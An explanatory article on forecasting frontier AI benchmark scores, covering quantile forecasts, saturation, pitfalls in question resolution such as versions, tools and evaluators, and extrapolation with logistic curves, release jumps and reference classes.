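# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: how quantile forecasts are made, bounded and scored

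## What is a quantile forecast of a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to grade AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and FrontierMath has hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date. People who want to know how fast AI is improving try to predict frontier scores months ahead. A quantile forecast gives several possible scores, each with a stated probability that the actual score will be at or below it.

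Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, computes the frontier as a running maximum, the highest score any model has achieved by each date. A running maximum never falls, and it rises in jumps because it changes only when someone announces a better result. In December 2024, OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, were collecting predictions of that score at the time. By the end of 2024, the best score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 that they had received before the announcement.

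### Why scores trace an S

Frontier scores tend to start low, climb steeply and then flatten. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple assumption about why. A system's score rises roughly in step with its capability, except where the test is far too hard for it (it gets about 0%) or far too easy (about 100%). They smooth the corners with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

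score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the steepness, which depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, systems 3, 2 and 1 units below the difficulty score about 5%, 12% and 27%, and systems 1, 2 and 3 units above it score about 73%, 88% and 95%. A one-unit improvement therefore adds about 23 points in the middle of the curve and 7 near the top. Ho and colleagues also find that frontier capability has grown at a roughly steady rate, so frontier scores plotted over time also follow an S-curve.

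*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes the flattening to the mix of tasks. Most capable models soon solve a large share of any benchmark, but a small remainder, the hard tail, remains unsolved for much longer.

The curve can start above 0% and level off below 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the benchmark can keep even a perfect system below 100%. The highest score such a system could get is the effective ceiling. Top scores on most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) takes this as a sign that good writing is partly a matter of taste.

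Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, but not on every benchmark. Krakauer fitted two S-shaped curves and a straight line to the frontier scores on five well-known benchmarks, and the straight line fit best on two of them, though each fit rests on ten points or fewer. Revisions to a benchmark also make its scores harder to compare over time. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report by the research group Epoch AI on tests of the hardest part of FrontierMath, says that the model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for a later model. These two scores don't belong on the same curve, because Epoch AI has revised the problem set since the first test and now files the old results under *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

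At the flat top, a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top scores be too close to tell apart statistically and that they be near the ceiling. If the top scores bunch together lower down, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) drops the condition about the ceiling, and Krakauer treats scores above 90% as saturated. Passing human performance doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated, because systems can do so and still differ clearly from one another.

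Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index measures only how close the top five scores are to each other, so some of the 29 may be stagnant, as they define the term.

### Reading an invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster has to predict the best score on some test on 31 December, and answers with five percentiles:

- 10th percentile: 62
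- 25th percentile: 70
- 50th percentile: 78
- 75th percentile: 85
- 90th percentile: 91

Each of these is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below, according to the forecaster. The 0.9 quantile is the same as the 90th percentile. The 50th percentile is the median, here 78, and the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below it.

The 75th percentile of this forecast is 85, so the forecaster gives a 75% chance to a score of 85 or less and a 25% chance to a higher one. An 80% credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes will contain the outcome with 80% probability. Here it runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, or 62 to 91. The 50% interval runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, or 70 to 85.

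Plotting the five points with scores on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, then joining them, gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF). The CDF shows the probability that the outcome is at or below each score, so it never slopes downward. Between the stated scores, the probability depends a little on how one joins the points. With straight lines, the chance of a score of 80 or less is 50% plus two sevenths of the next 25%, or about 57%, so the chance of a score above 80 is about 43%.

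Probability density is the slope of the CDF, or the probability per point of score. It is highest around the scores the forecaster considers most likely.

| Best score on 31 December | Probability | Width of band | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 62 | 10% | depends on the current record | – |
| 62 to 70 | 15% | 8 points | 1.9% per point |
| 70 to 78 | 25% | 8 points | 3.1% per point |
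| 78 to 85 | 25% | 7 points | 3.6% per point |
| 85 to 91 | 15% | 6 points | 2.5% per point |
| Above 91 | 10% | 9 points | 1.1% per point |

The forecast's 80% interval is lopsided, reaching 16 points below the median and only 13 above, as one would expect when scores can't exceed 100. The five numbers also give almost no information about the tails. The top 10% of the probability could sit mostly at 92 or mostly at 99, and a reader can't tell which.

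On a continuous scale, the probability of any exact value is zero. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives this as the reason for grading a forecast by its probability density at the outcome. Real benchmark scores, however, come in steps. A system that solves 34 of Cybench's 40 tasks scores exactly 85%, so the probability of scoring above 85% differs from the probability of scoring at least 85%.

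Forecasters rarely type in five percentiles. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) introduced numerical questions to the site. Users answer these by dragging and mixing bell-shaped curves to spread a fixed amount of probability over a range, more narrowly the surer they are, and the site calculates the percentiles. Ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Their combined forecast had quartiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles) of 90.5, 94.2 and 96.9, with 0.4% of the probability below 64.6.

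Manifold, a play-money prediction market, splits the scale into bands and lets traders price each one. At one point in its market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, whose deadline is the end of 2026, prices implied a 27% chance of a score below 60 and a 30% chance of one between 60 and 70. The straight-line method gives a median of about 68 and an 80% interval from about 48 to 85. The band from 90 up, which would include GPT-6 Astra's 98%, was priced at 4%.

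### Why one number is not enough

A second forecaster might have the same median of 78 but be much more confident, with a 10th percentile of 75 and a 90th percentile of 81. If both forecasters reported only their medians, their forecasts would be identical.

Suppose a laboratory requires stricter security for models that score above 85 on the test. Preparing in advance costs 1 unit of money, and a score above 85 without preparation costs 5. Preparing is therefore worth it if the chance of a score above 85 is more than one in five, whatever the median forecast is. That chance is 25% under the wide forecast, so the laboratory should prepare, but below 10% under the narrow one, in which case it should wait.

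The width is only as good as the forecaster's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen.

A published range can describe forecasters' own uncertainty or their disagreement with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts what share of American work hours AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. The two ranges are nearly identical, but the first describes how much the experts differ from each other and the second how unsure each of them is. Across all the questions that allowed this comparison, disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation. Some summaries give a single number instead of a range, such as the group forecast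 in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which is the median of everyone's medians.

### Who asks, and what for

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a yearly survey with AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. The first survey, by Binksmith and colleagues, had 421 respondents. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, about half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research and development, because the organisers wanted to track whether AI was on its way to automating that work. They also wanted to record predictions before the outcomes were known.

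Research institutes collect these forecasts to inform policymakers. Murphy and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, survey a panel of 339 experts about once a month. One of their first questions was about the highest FrontierMath accuracy at several future dates. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round, in which the institute asked about a hard programming benchmark as an indicator of how far AI might come to improve AI.

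Model developers also have an interest in forecasts. Google DeepMind funded the work of Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors were from the company. The work also produced a method for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

All of these people care about something larger than the score, and even a good forecast of the score is only weak evidence about that larger thing. For example, RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, has tidy tasks with quick feedback, and Epoch AI warns that a high score on it would not show that AI can automate real research.

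### What a question must fix in advance

Two people who agree about AI can still give different quantiles if they interpret the question differently. The question must therefore specify six things before anyone answers it.

- The benchmark, down to the version. Binksmith and colleagues tied their Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original paper of August 2024, in case the maintainers changed them. The Manifold market on FrontierMath does the reverse and moves to an updated problem set if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty.
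- The eligible systems, and how many tries they get. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified when the record was 55%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because it was the best of five attempts and they accept only one.
- The source of the number. In a prediction market on the same benchmark, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, AI Digest's figure decides the outcome, and a score exactly on the boundary between two bands goes to the higher one.
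- The date whose score counts, which in all of these examples is 31 December.
- The permitted range. Most benchmarks stop at 100%, but RE-Bench sets 1 as the level of a human expert's solution, and systems can beat it. Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that. The author also has to decide whether forecasters may place probability beyond either end of the range.
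- The scoring rule, and the moment at which it applies. Metaculus graded the SWE-bench forecasts as they stood on 17 February 2025, eight days after the question opened and more than ten months before the date it was about.

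## What exactly counts as the score on the resolution date?

Even when a question is carefully specified, its answer depends on when results are published. In August and September 2021, professional forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, as of 30 June 2022. The record was then about 7%, and their central prediction was 12.7%. By coincidence, a new paper came out on 30 June 2022 itself and reported 50.3%, using a system that must have existed before that day. The prediction was therefore nearly 38 points too low, but it would have been about six points too high if the paper had come out a day later.

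Resolution criteria determine how a forecasting question is officially settled, or resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. Its criteria included being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which a trader could argue covers even a brief interruption. Benchmark scores can be ambiguous too, because they can differ by ten points or more depending on who ran the test, with which tools and on which version.

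### The best of what people publish

The frontier score is the highest eligible result published so far, so it can fall only if someone withdraws or regrades an old result. It tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if no system improves. Suppose ten equally good systems each have an even chance on every problem in a set of 43, the present size of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Each has an expected score of 50%, but the standard deviation of a single run is about 7.6 points, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 62%. On a test of 2,500 problems, the highest would average only about 51.5%. Luck matters less for real systems, because they solve some problems every time and others never, but it still raises the best score on a small test.

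The score also depends on which models someone has tested, and on which tasks. The 2025 AI Digest survey settled its RE-Bench question at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them. Leaving out two tasks can also change the theoretical maximum of the average, which is 1.82 over all seven tasks but could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing.

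A score counts only once it is public, which may be long after it is first measured. One forecaster stayed out of a question on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking invites scrutiny, but the highest published score reached 82%, well above the median forecast. Developers had more reason to publicize high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic often listed that benchmark first when announcing a new model, and some people had the job of raising the score on it.

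The frontier score can also understate what existing systems can do collectively. Epoch AI ran many models on SWE-bench Verified and found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them. The survey's answer for the best single system at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

### Who ran the test, and with what help

OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, but o3 reached at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's own runs. The survey's organisers gave respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point, then resolved the question using Epoch AI's runs, at 40.7%. That is about 16 points above OpenAI's figure for o3 and 22 above Epoch AI's, so anyone who extrapolated from the starting point was comparing scores from two different evaluators.

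Epoch AI says that its figures are often somewhat lower than OpenAI's. Different test settings can explain such gaps without anyone cheating. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code, must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), and gets no credit for the problem if it passes a million. A developer that allows more tokens might get a higher score from the same model. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a good reason to prefer the independent score when both exist.

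There was a dispute over whether MATH scores achieved with tools should count. The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%. That August, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. This was too late for the June question, but a reader asked whether the result would have counted, having found nothing in the text of one Metaculus question that excluded it. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a comment on another Metaculus question had ruled out calculators early in 2022. Answers in the AIME, one of the contests behind the benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short script can often try them all. The people whose scores were used for comparison also had no calculators. The same person did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them.

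Training data can disqualify a result too. The paper behind the 69.6% also described a better way to choose among a model's answers, which raised accuracy by about 10%. That improvement didn't count because the method was trained on data that the rules excluded.

### When the test itself changes

OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday computer tasks, changed while the 2025 survey's question about it was unresolved. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July and later rewrote a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can also change. After Epoch AI published its analysis of the survey, the official answer was revised from 66.3% to 72.6%. A forecast of 70% therefore went from too high to too low, although the revision didn't reflect a new model.

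FrontierMath changed more openly. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the new version as evidence of a significant increase in mathematical ability, but some of the rise in any model's score comes from the corrections. If a forecast made in April was for a December score, that score would combine the effect of the corrections with any gain in ability.

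Epoch AI kept the first version available and rescored a selection of notable models on the second. A question writer needs those models' scores on both versions to work out how much of a rise came from the new answer key.

People may also stop using a benchmark before a question about it resolves. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such a verdict doesn't lower the running maximum, but if developers stop publishing scores, an open question may resolve to an old record while the newest systems go untested. The forecaster then has to predict how long people will keep using the benchmark.

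Question writers can prepare for this in a few ways, each with drawbacks. A successor clause like the one in Manifold's FrontierMath market requires somebody to judge whether a set with 42% of its problems corrected or removed is still comparably difficult. Question writers can instead name an archived version, as the 2025 survey did for Cybench. That keeps the task fixed but preserves every error, and nobody may bother to run new models on an old set.

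As a last resort, the organisers annul the question and score nobody. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could be used for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. Annulment is fair to each forecaster, but it can distort the overall record. People are most likely to abandon a test after AI has done unexpectedly well on it, so annulling those questions may remove some of the forecasters' worst misses.

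### One exam, several answers

Forecasting questions about Humanity's Last Exam have had most of these problems. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the data company Scale AI and the exam's other contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, some with images.

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) asked for the best score on the full Humanity's Last Exam before 2026. Metaculus scored the forecasts as they stood on 22 March 2025. Twelve days later, the exam's makers finished removing faulty questions and ones whose answers were easy to find on the web, and replacing some of them with questions from a reserve. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the current version of Scale's leaderboard, reports that scores stayed about the same.

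Tools make a much bigger difference to the score. Scale's board leaves out systems that can use tools, while Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects developers' own reports for them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same Scale board at an earlier web address, showed a top score of 25.3% on 7 August 2025. A month before, xAI had reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools, and 50.7% on the 2,158 questions without images. Web search may inflate such scores, because copies of the exam are online. Zoom marks which developers say they filtered out those copies, but it also includes its own entries in the ranking.

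Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* adds another set of independent runs, on the text-only questions. Scale also has a separate board called Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond). A person looking up "the" record in 2026 could therefore find any of these:

| Source | What the score covers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, July 2026 | Full exam, tools allowed, developers' reports | 64.7% |
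| Scale Labs, late 2026 | Diamond board | 60.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | Text-only questions, independent runs | 55.5% |
| Scale Labs, December 2026 | Full exam, Scale's own runs | 54.8% |
| CAIS dashboard, 2 February 2026 | CAIS's own runs | 38.3% |

Two Manifold markets on the best score at the end of 2025 show how much the choice matters. In *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, traders bet on ten-point bands. The market's creator named Scale's board as the source "if it remains up to date", with a consensus of reliable sources or of moderators as the fallback. One trader asked whether models with tools or web search were eligible. Another replied that an AI with tools is still an AI, and a third asked about live chat with human experts. The creator, who held a position in the market, edited the criteria so that the outcome would no longer depend on their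 own opinion. *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* used thresholds, such as "above 50%", and accepted Scale's board "or other credible sources".

The best score that a developer had reported for the full exam by the end of 2025 was 53.0%, which Zoom announced for its own system on 29 December. OpenAI had reported exactly 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. The best score in CAIS's independent runs was still 38.3% the following February. The market with bands would therefore resolve to 50–60 on developers' reports and to 30–40 on CAIS's runs. OpenAI's score alone would have been enough for the 50–60 band, because a score on a boundary goes to the higher band, but only Zoom's, announced two days before the deadline, meets the other market's threshold of "above 50%".

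Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) defines the score much more precisely. The answer is the figure in one column of CAIS's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on that day. The scores are comparable because CAIS tests the models itself, as its newsletter *AISN 66* explains. A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), breaks ties in favor of the model that reached the score first. Both questions are still open. Early forecasts gave the score a 34% chance of falling between 50 and 55, a 45% chance of 55–65 and a 21% chance of 65–75.

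CAIS may not have tested the newest models by 18 December. It also maintains HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected fork of the exam in which harder questions have replaced some easy ones. If the dashboard column switches to that version, people could dispute whether the question's wording covers it. The top score on Scale's board, 54.8%, is 1,370 correct answers out of 2,500, and five more would bring it to 55%, the edge of a band. If CAIS's figure is about the same, the choice of AI model to grade the answers could decide the band, since Scale Labs warns that different graders can produce small differences.

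On the exchange Kalshi, traders can bet on whether any model will reach a given score on Humanity's Last Exam before 31 December 2026, as verified on CAIS's website for the exam. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) recorded a price of 56 cents on the dollar in May for a score of at least 60%, or roughly a 56% chance. Anthropic had reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the contract would already have paid out under a rule that accepted developers' reports. Only about $17 had been traded, so the price is weak evidence of what anyone believed. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* lists a price of 37 cents for a similar market on whether one of Moonshot's Kimi models will reach 55%. That market also uses CAIS's site, although Moonshot itself reports 56.0% for Kimi K3.

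Kalshi's contracts close as soon as a model qualifies, whereas Good Judgment Open checks the dashboard once. If CAIS posted a high score in November and withdrew it in early December, Kalshi could already have paid out on it, but Good Judgment Open would not count it.

### Rules for a sturdier question

- Name one source, down to the column, and save a copy on the day. List the fallbacks in order, in case the page moves or goes stale.
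- Take the starting score from the source that will settle the question. Otherwise a gap like the one over o3 looks like progress, or hides it.
- Write the rules on tools, number of attempts, training data and images into the question itself. A ruling in a comment elsewhere is easy to miss.
- Count every system released by the deadline, but wait a month before reading the result, so that evaluators can catch up. After that, leave the answer alone.
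- Ask about several dates. No cut-off can stop a large result from landing on it, but forecasts for a series of dates show whether the forecaster was wrong about the trend or only about the week.
- Allow a successor to the named version only if the maintainers have scored the same systems on both, and annul the question if neither is usable. Publish the annulled questions along with the rest of the record.
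- Say which band a score on the boundary belongs to, and let someone with no stake in the outcome make the ruling.

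## How is a benchmark's own past turned into a forecast?

Once a question names its source and version, the simplest way to answer it is to extrapolate from the benchmark's past scores. The forecaster lists the record scores with their dates, chooses a type of curve, fits it, finds its value on the resolution date and puts a spread around that value. Ordinary software can fit the curve in seconds. Choosing the spread is the hardest part, because a benchmark usually has only a handful of record scores.

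The scores should all come from the source that will settle the question and from one version of the test, each dated to when it became public. The list should also run up to today, because a recent period without new records is evidence too. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, fitted a curve to the best scores on RE-Bench and then warned that it probably rose slightly too fast. METR, the research group that created the benchmark, had reported no new record in the first three months of 2025.

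### Three curves

With t as time in years, the usual candidates are:

- Straight line: score = a + b·t
- Logistic: score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))
- Gompertz: score = L · e^(−e^(−k(t − m)))

In the straight line, a is the starting score and b is the yearly gain. In the logistic and Gompertz curves, L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the date of fastest progress. The logistic is the S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, but with an adjustable ceiling and with the date in place of capability. It is symmetrical and climbs fastest at half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve climbs fastest at a lower point, about 37% of its ceiling, and then takes longer to flatten.

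Both S-curves can take a fourth parameter, a floor that accounts for lucky guesses. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) set this floor in advance from the number of answer options instead of estimating it from the data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that fixing a known ceiling also leaves one fewer parameter to estimate.

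Krakauer gave his S-shaped curves floors and fitted all three types to the frontier scores on MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). He compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter to a measure of misfit and ranks the lowest total best.

| Benchmark | Record scores | Best curve | Lead over the runner-up | Fitted ceiling |
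|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 0.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | 0.8 | – |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | 7.5 | – |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 1.1 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 0.1 | 92% |

Statisticians usually treat an AIC lead of less than 2 as no preference, so only MATH has a clear winner. On GPQA Diamond, both S-curves beat the straight line by about 13 but are practically tied. Ordinary AIC also favors complicated curves too much when there are so few points. With the standard correction for small samples, the straight line would win on at least four of the five benchmarks. This shows only that seven or ten scores are too few to support four parameters, not that progress was linear. The HumanEval ceiling of 104% is impossible, and Krakauer takes it as a sign that the scores had not yet begun to flatten.

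### A score of 40%, one year on

The logit converts a percentage into a number that has no upper or lower limit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94. On this scale, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line with slope k. The forecaster can therefore convert the scores to logits, fit a line, extend it and convert the result back to a percentage.

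Suppose the frontier score is 40% and has been rising by 1.8 logits a year. The logit of 40% is −0.405, so in a year it should be 1.395, which converts back to 80.1%. Suppose also that the forecast in logits is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. Its 10th and 90th percentiles then lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.77 logits, from the median. They convert back to 65.2% and 89.7%. The interval between them reaches 15 points below the median and 10 above it, and no quantile can exceed 100%.

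The slope of a logistic curve at a score p is k·p·(1 − p). With k = 1.8 a year and a current score of 40%, the slope is 1.8 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 43 points a year. A straight line with that slope reaches 83% after one year and an impossible 126% after two.

If errors in the answer key cap scores at 93%, the forecaster divides the current score by 0.93, converts the result to logits, adds 1.8 as before, converts back and multiplies by 0.93. This lowers the one-year forecast to 76.3%.

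| Curve | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 80.1% | 96.1% |
| Logistic, ceiling 93% | 76.3% | 89.8% |
| Straight line | 83% | 126% |

At one year, the straight-line forecast and the first logistic forecast differ by three points, far less than the spread around either. A forecaster with a short lead time and a mid-range score can use the line without much harm. The choice of curve matters far more at two years, or when the score is already near the top of the scale.

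To keep scores within limits, Cai and colleagues instead use the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If the expected score is μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less scatter. The distribution narrows as μ approaches 0 or 1, much as a fixed spread in logits does when converted to scores.

### What the early scores leave open

In the worked example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1.8 gives scores of 9.9% last year, 40% today and 80% next year. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 70% and a steepness of 2.09 gives the same scores for last year and today but predicts 64% next year. An older score hardly helps to choose between them, because the curves give 1.8% and 1.4% for two years ago, a difference of about two problems on a 500-problem test.

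While scores are low, an S-curve grows almost exponentially and its ceiling barely affects it. Greater steepness can then offset a lower ceiling. Growth may also slow differently than it does in a logistic curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots five curves that start with the same value and slope. Three level off at 0.5, 1 and 2, and one never levels off.

With simulated logistic data, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when it used only early and middle observations. When it used only middle and late observations, it could not estimate the growth rate and starting value precisely. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to a benchmark's past scores can therefore estimate the ceiling well only once the scores have nearly levelled off.

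People who fit S-curves can predict a plateau too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples, including official forecasts that predicted year after year that solar power's growth would level off, while it continued at the same rate. The worst case it gives is from a Wharton team, which fitted flattening curves to METR's graph of AI capabilities in early 2026. Unlike METR's measure, a percentage score has an upper limit and must eventually flatten, but a forecaster can still be badly wrong about when.

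Fitting software reports an error for each parameter, and many forecasters turn those errors directly into an interval. This interval is usually too narrow because it assumes that the curve is the right one and that the scores scatter around it independently. A running maximum stays flat and then jumps, so the curve's errors in neighbouring months tend to have the same sign, and a dozen monthly points contain much less information than a dozen independent ones would. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses bootstrapping, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data. This drops some of the assumptions about scatter, but every refit still uses the same type of curve, and resampling can't produce a kind of jump that the history doesn't contain.

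Lifland and Jurkovic's RE-Bench curve shows how much such an interval can leave out. They set the floor at 0 and drew the ceiling from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5, their threshold for saturation, sometime in 2026, and changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year. The 80% interval on their graph covers only this uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warn that it is "not meant to represent an epistemic state". Although they were looking at the same curve, Lifland's personal 80% interval, September 2025 to January 2031, was more than four times as wide as Jurkovic's, August 2025 to November 2026.

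### Adding release jumps

A smooth curve spreads progress evenly over the year, but real records are set when particular models are released. In the worked example, suppose that record-setting releases come at random, four a year on average, and that each adds 0.45 logits. The average gain is still 1.8 logits a year. The number of releases in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for events that occur independently at a steady average rate.

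| Records in the year | Chance of this many or fewer | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 80.1% |
| 7 | 94.9% | 94.0% |

The 10th percentile is now 62.1% and the 90th is 94.0%. This interval is wider than before, although only the number of releases is uncertain. The score has a 1.8% chance of staying at 40%. The smooth forecast gives barely 0.1% to a score of 40% or less, and nearly all of that goes to scores below 40%, even though a running maximum can't fall. The example is crude because real gains vary in size, which would widen the interval, and laboratories release models more regularly than a random process would, which would narrow it.

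Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, measured how much gains vary. They collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021, and fitted this model to the benchmarks with at least four records:

ln(gain in logits) = α + β·ln(n) + noise

Here n is the number of records on that benchmark. The average α was −1.545 and the average β was −0.573, so a typical first improvement is about 0.21 logits and a typical tenth one about 0.06. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so the 95% range for a single improvement runs from about a seventh of the typical size to seven times it. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large gains are rare but possible, with roughly one improvement in 50 being more than seven times the typical size. Across 20 benchmarks that each see four records a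 year, one or two gains of this size should be expected annually.

To forecast a score on a date, the forecaster also has to estimate when new records will come. Erdil and Sevilla modeled this for speedrunning, in which people compete to finish video games as fast as possible and records are plentiful. Their program draws a waiting time until the next record, either from a fitted trend in past waiting times or from the past waiting times themselves. It then draws the size of the gain, and repeats both draws until it reaches the target date. After thousands of these simulations, the forecaster can read the quantiles off the simulated scores. Eight weeks ahead, the method had an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change.

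They did not simulate dates for AI benchmarks, none of which had more than 13 improvements. But they did find that waiting times in both the games and the benchmarks grew nothing like 2.7-fold with every record, which is roughly the growth expected if each record were the best so far of many random draws from a fixed distribution. This ruled out using that model as a shortcut.

### Borrowing from earlier benchmarks

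A new benchmark may have only two or three scores, too few for these methods. The forecaster can instead use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, by looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks changed after launch. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had made MATH, did this in July 2022, when the record on MATH had just jumped from about 7% to 50.3%. In Steinhardt (2022), *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the average rise works out at 2.9 points a month, and a straight line at that pace gives 85.1% for 30 June 2023.

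Steinhardt then looked at a chart of progress on older benchmarks. Scores on many of them had risen very quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. He guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its previous pace, which gives a forecast score of 71%. For MMLU, which was already past its initial period of fast gains, he assumed 75% of the previous pace.

The actual MATH score was 69.6%, so the straight line was more than 15 points too high and the slowed version was off by less than two. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the same two MATH scores, would have given about 89%, further off than the straight line. If the last jump was unusually large, an S-curve projects it forward as the normal rate, so an S-curve isn't automatically the cautious choice. The reference class corrected for this, but the 60% figure was a judgement from a chart, and one good result can't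 show that the judgement would work again.

Steinhardt also used history to estimate the chance of a jump from a new release. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, so a Poisson distribution gave an 18% chance of none in the next year. For papers aimed specifically at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gave a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%, but he settled on 12% for no significant progress of either kind, because a year without one would probably also be a year without the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH. That 12% is enough on its own to keep the forecast's 10th percentile near the existing record of 50.3%, however steep the trend.

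He also moved his forecast towards the Metaculus community's. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, his review a year later, the outcome fell at the 41st percentile of his final forecast.

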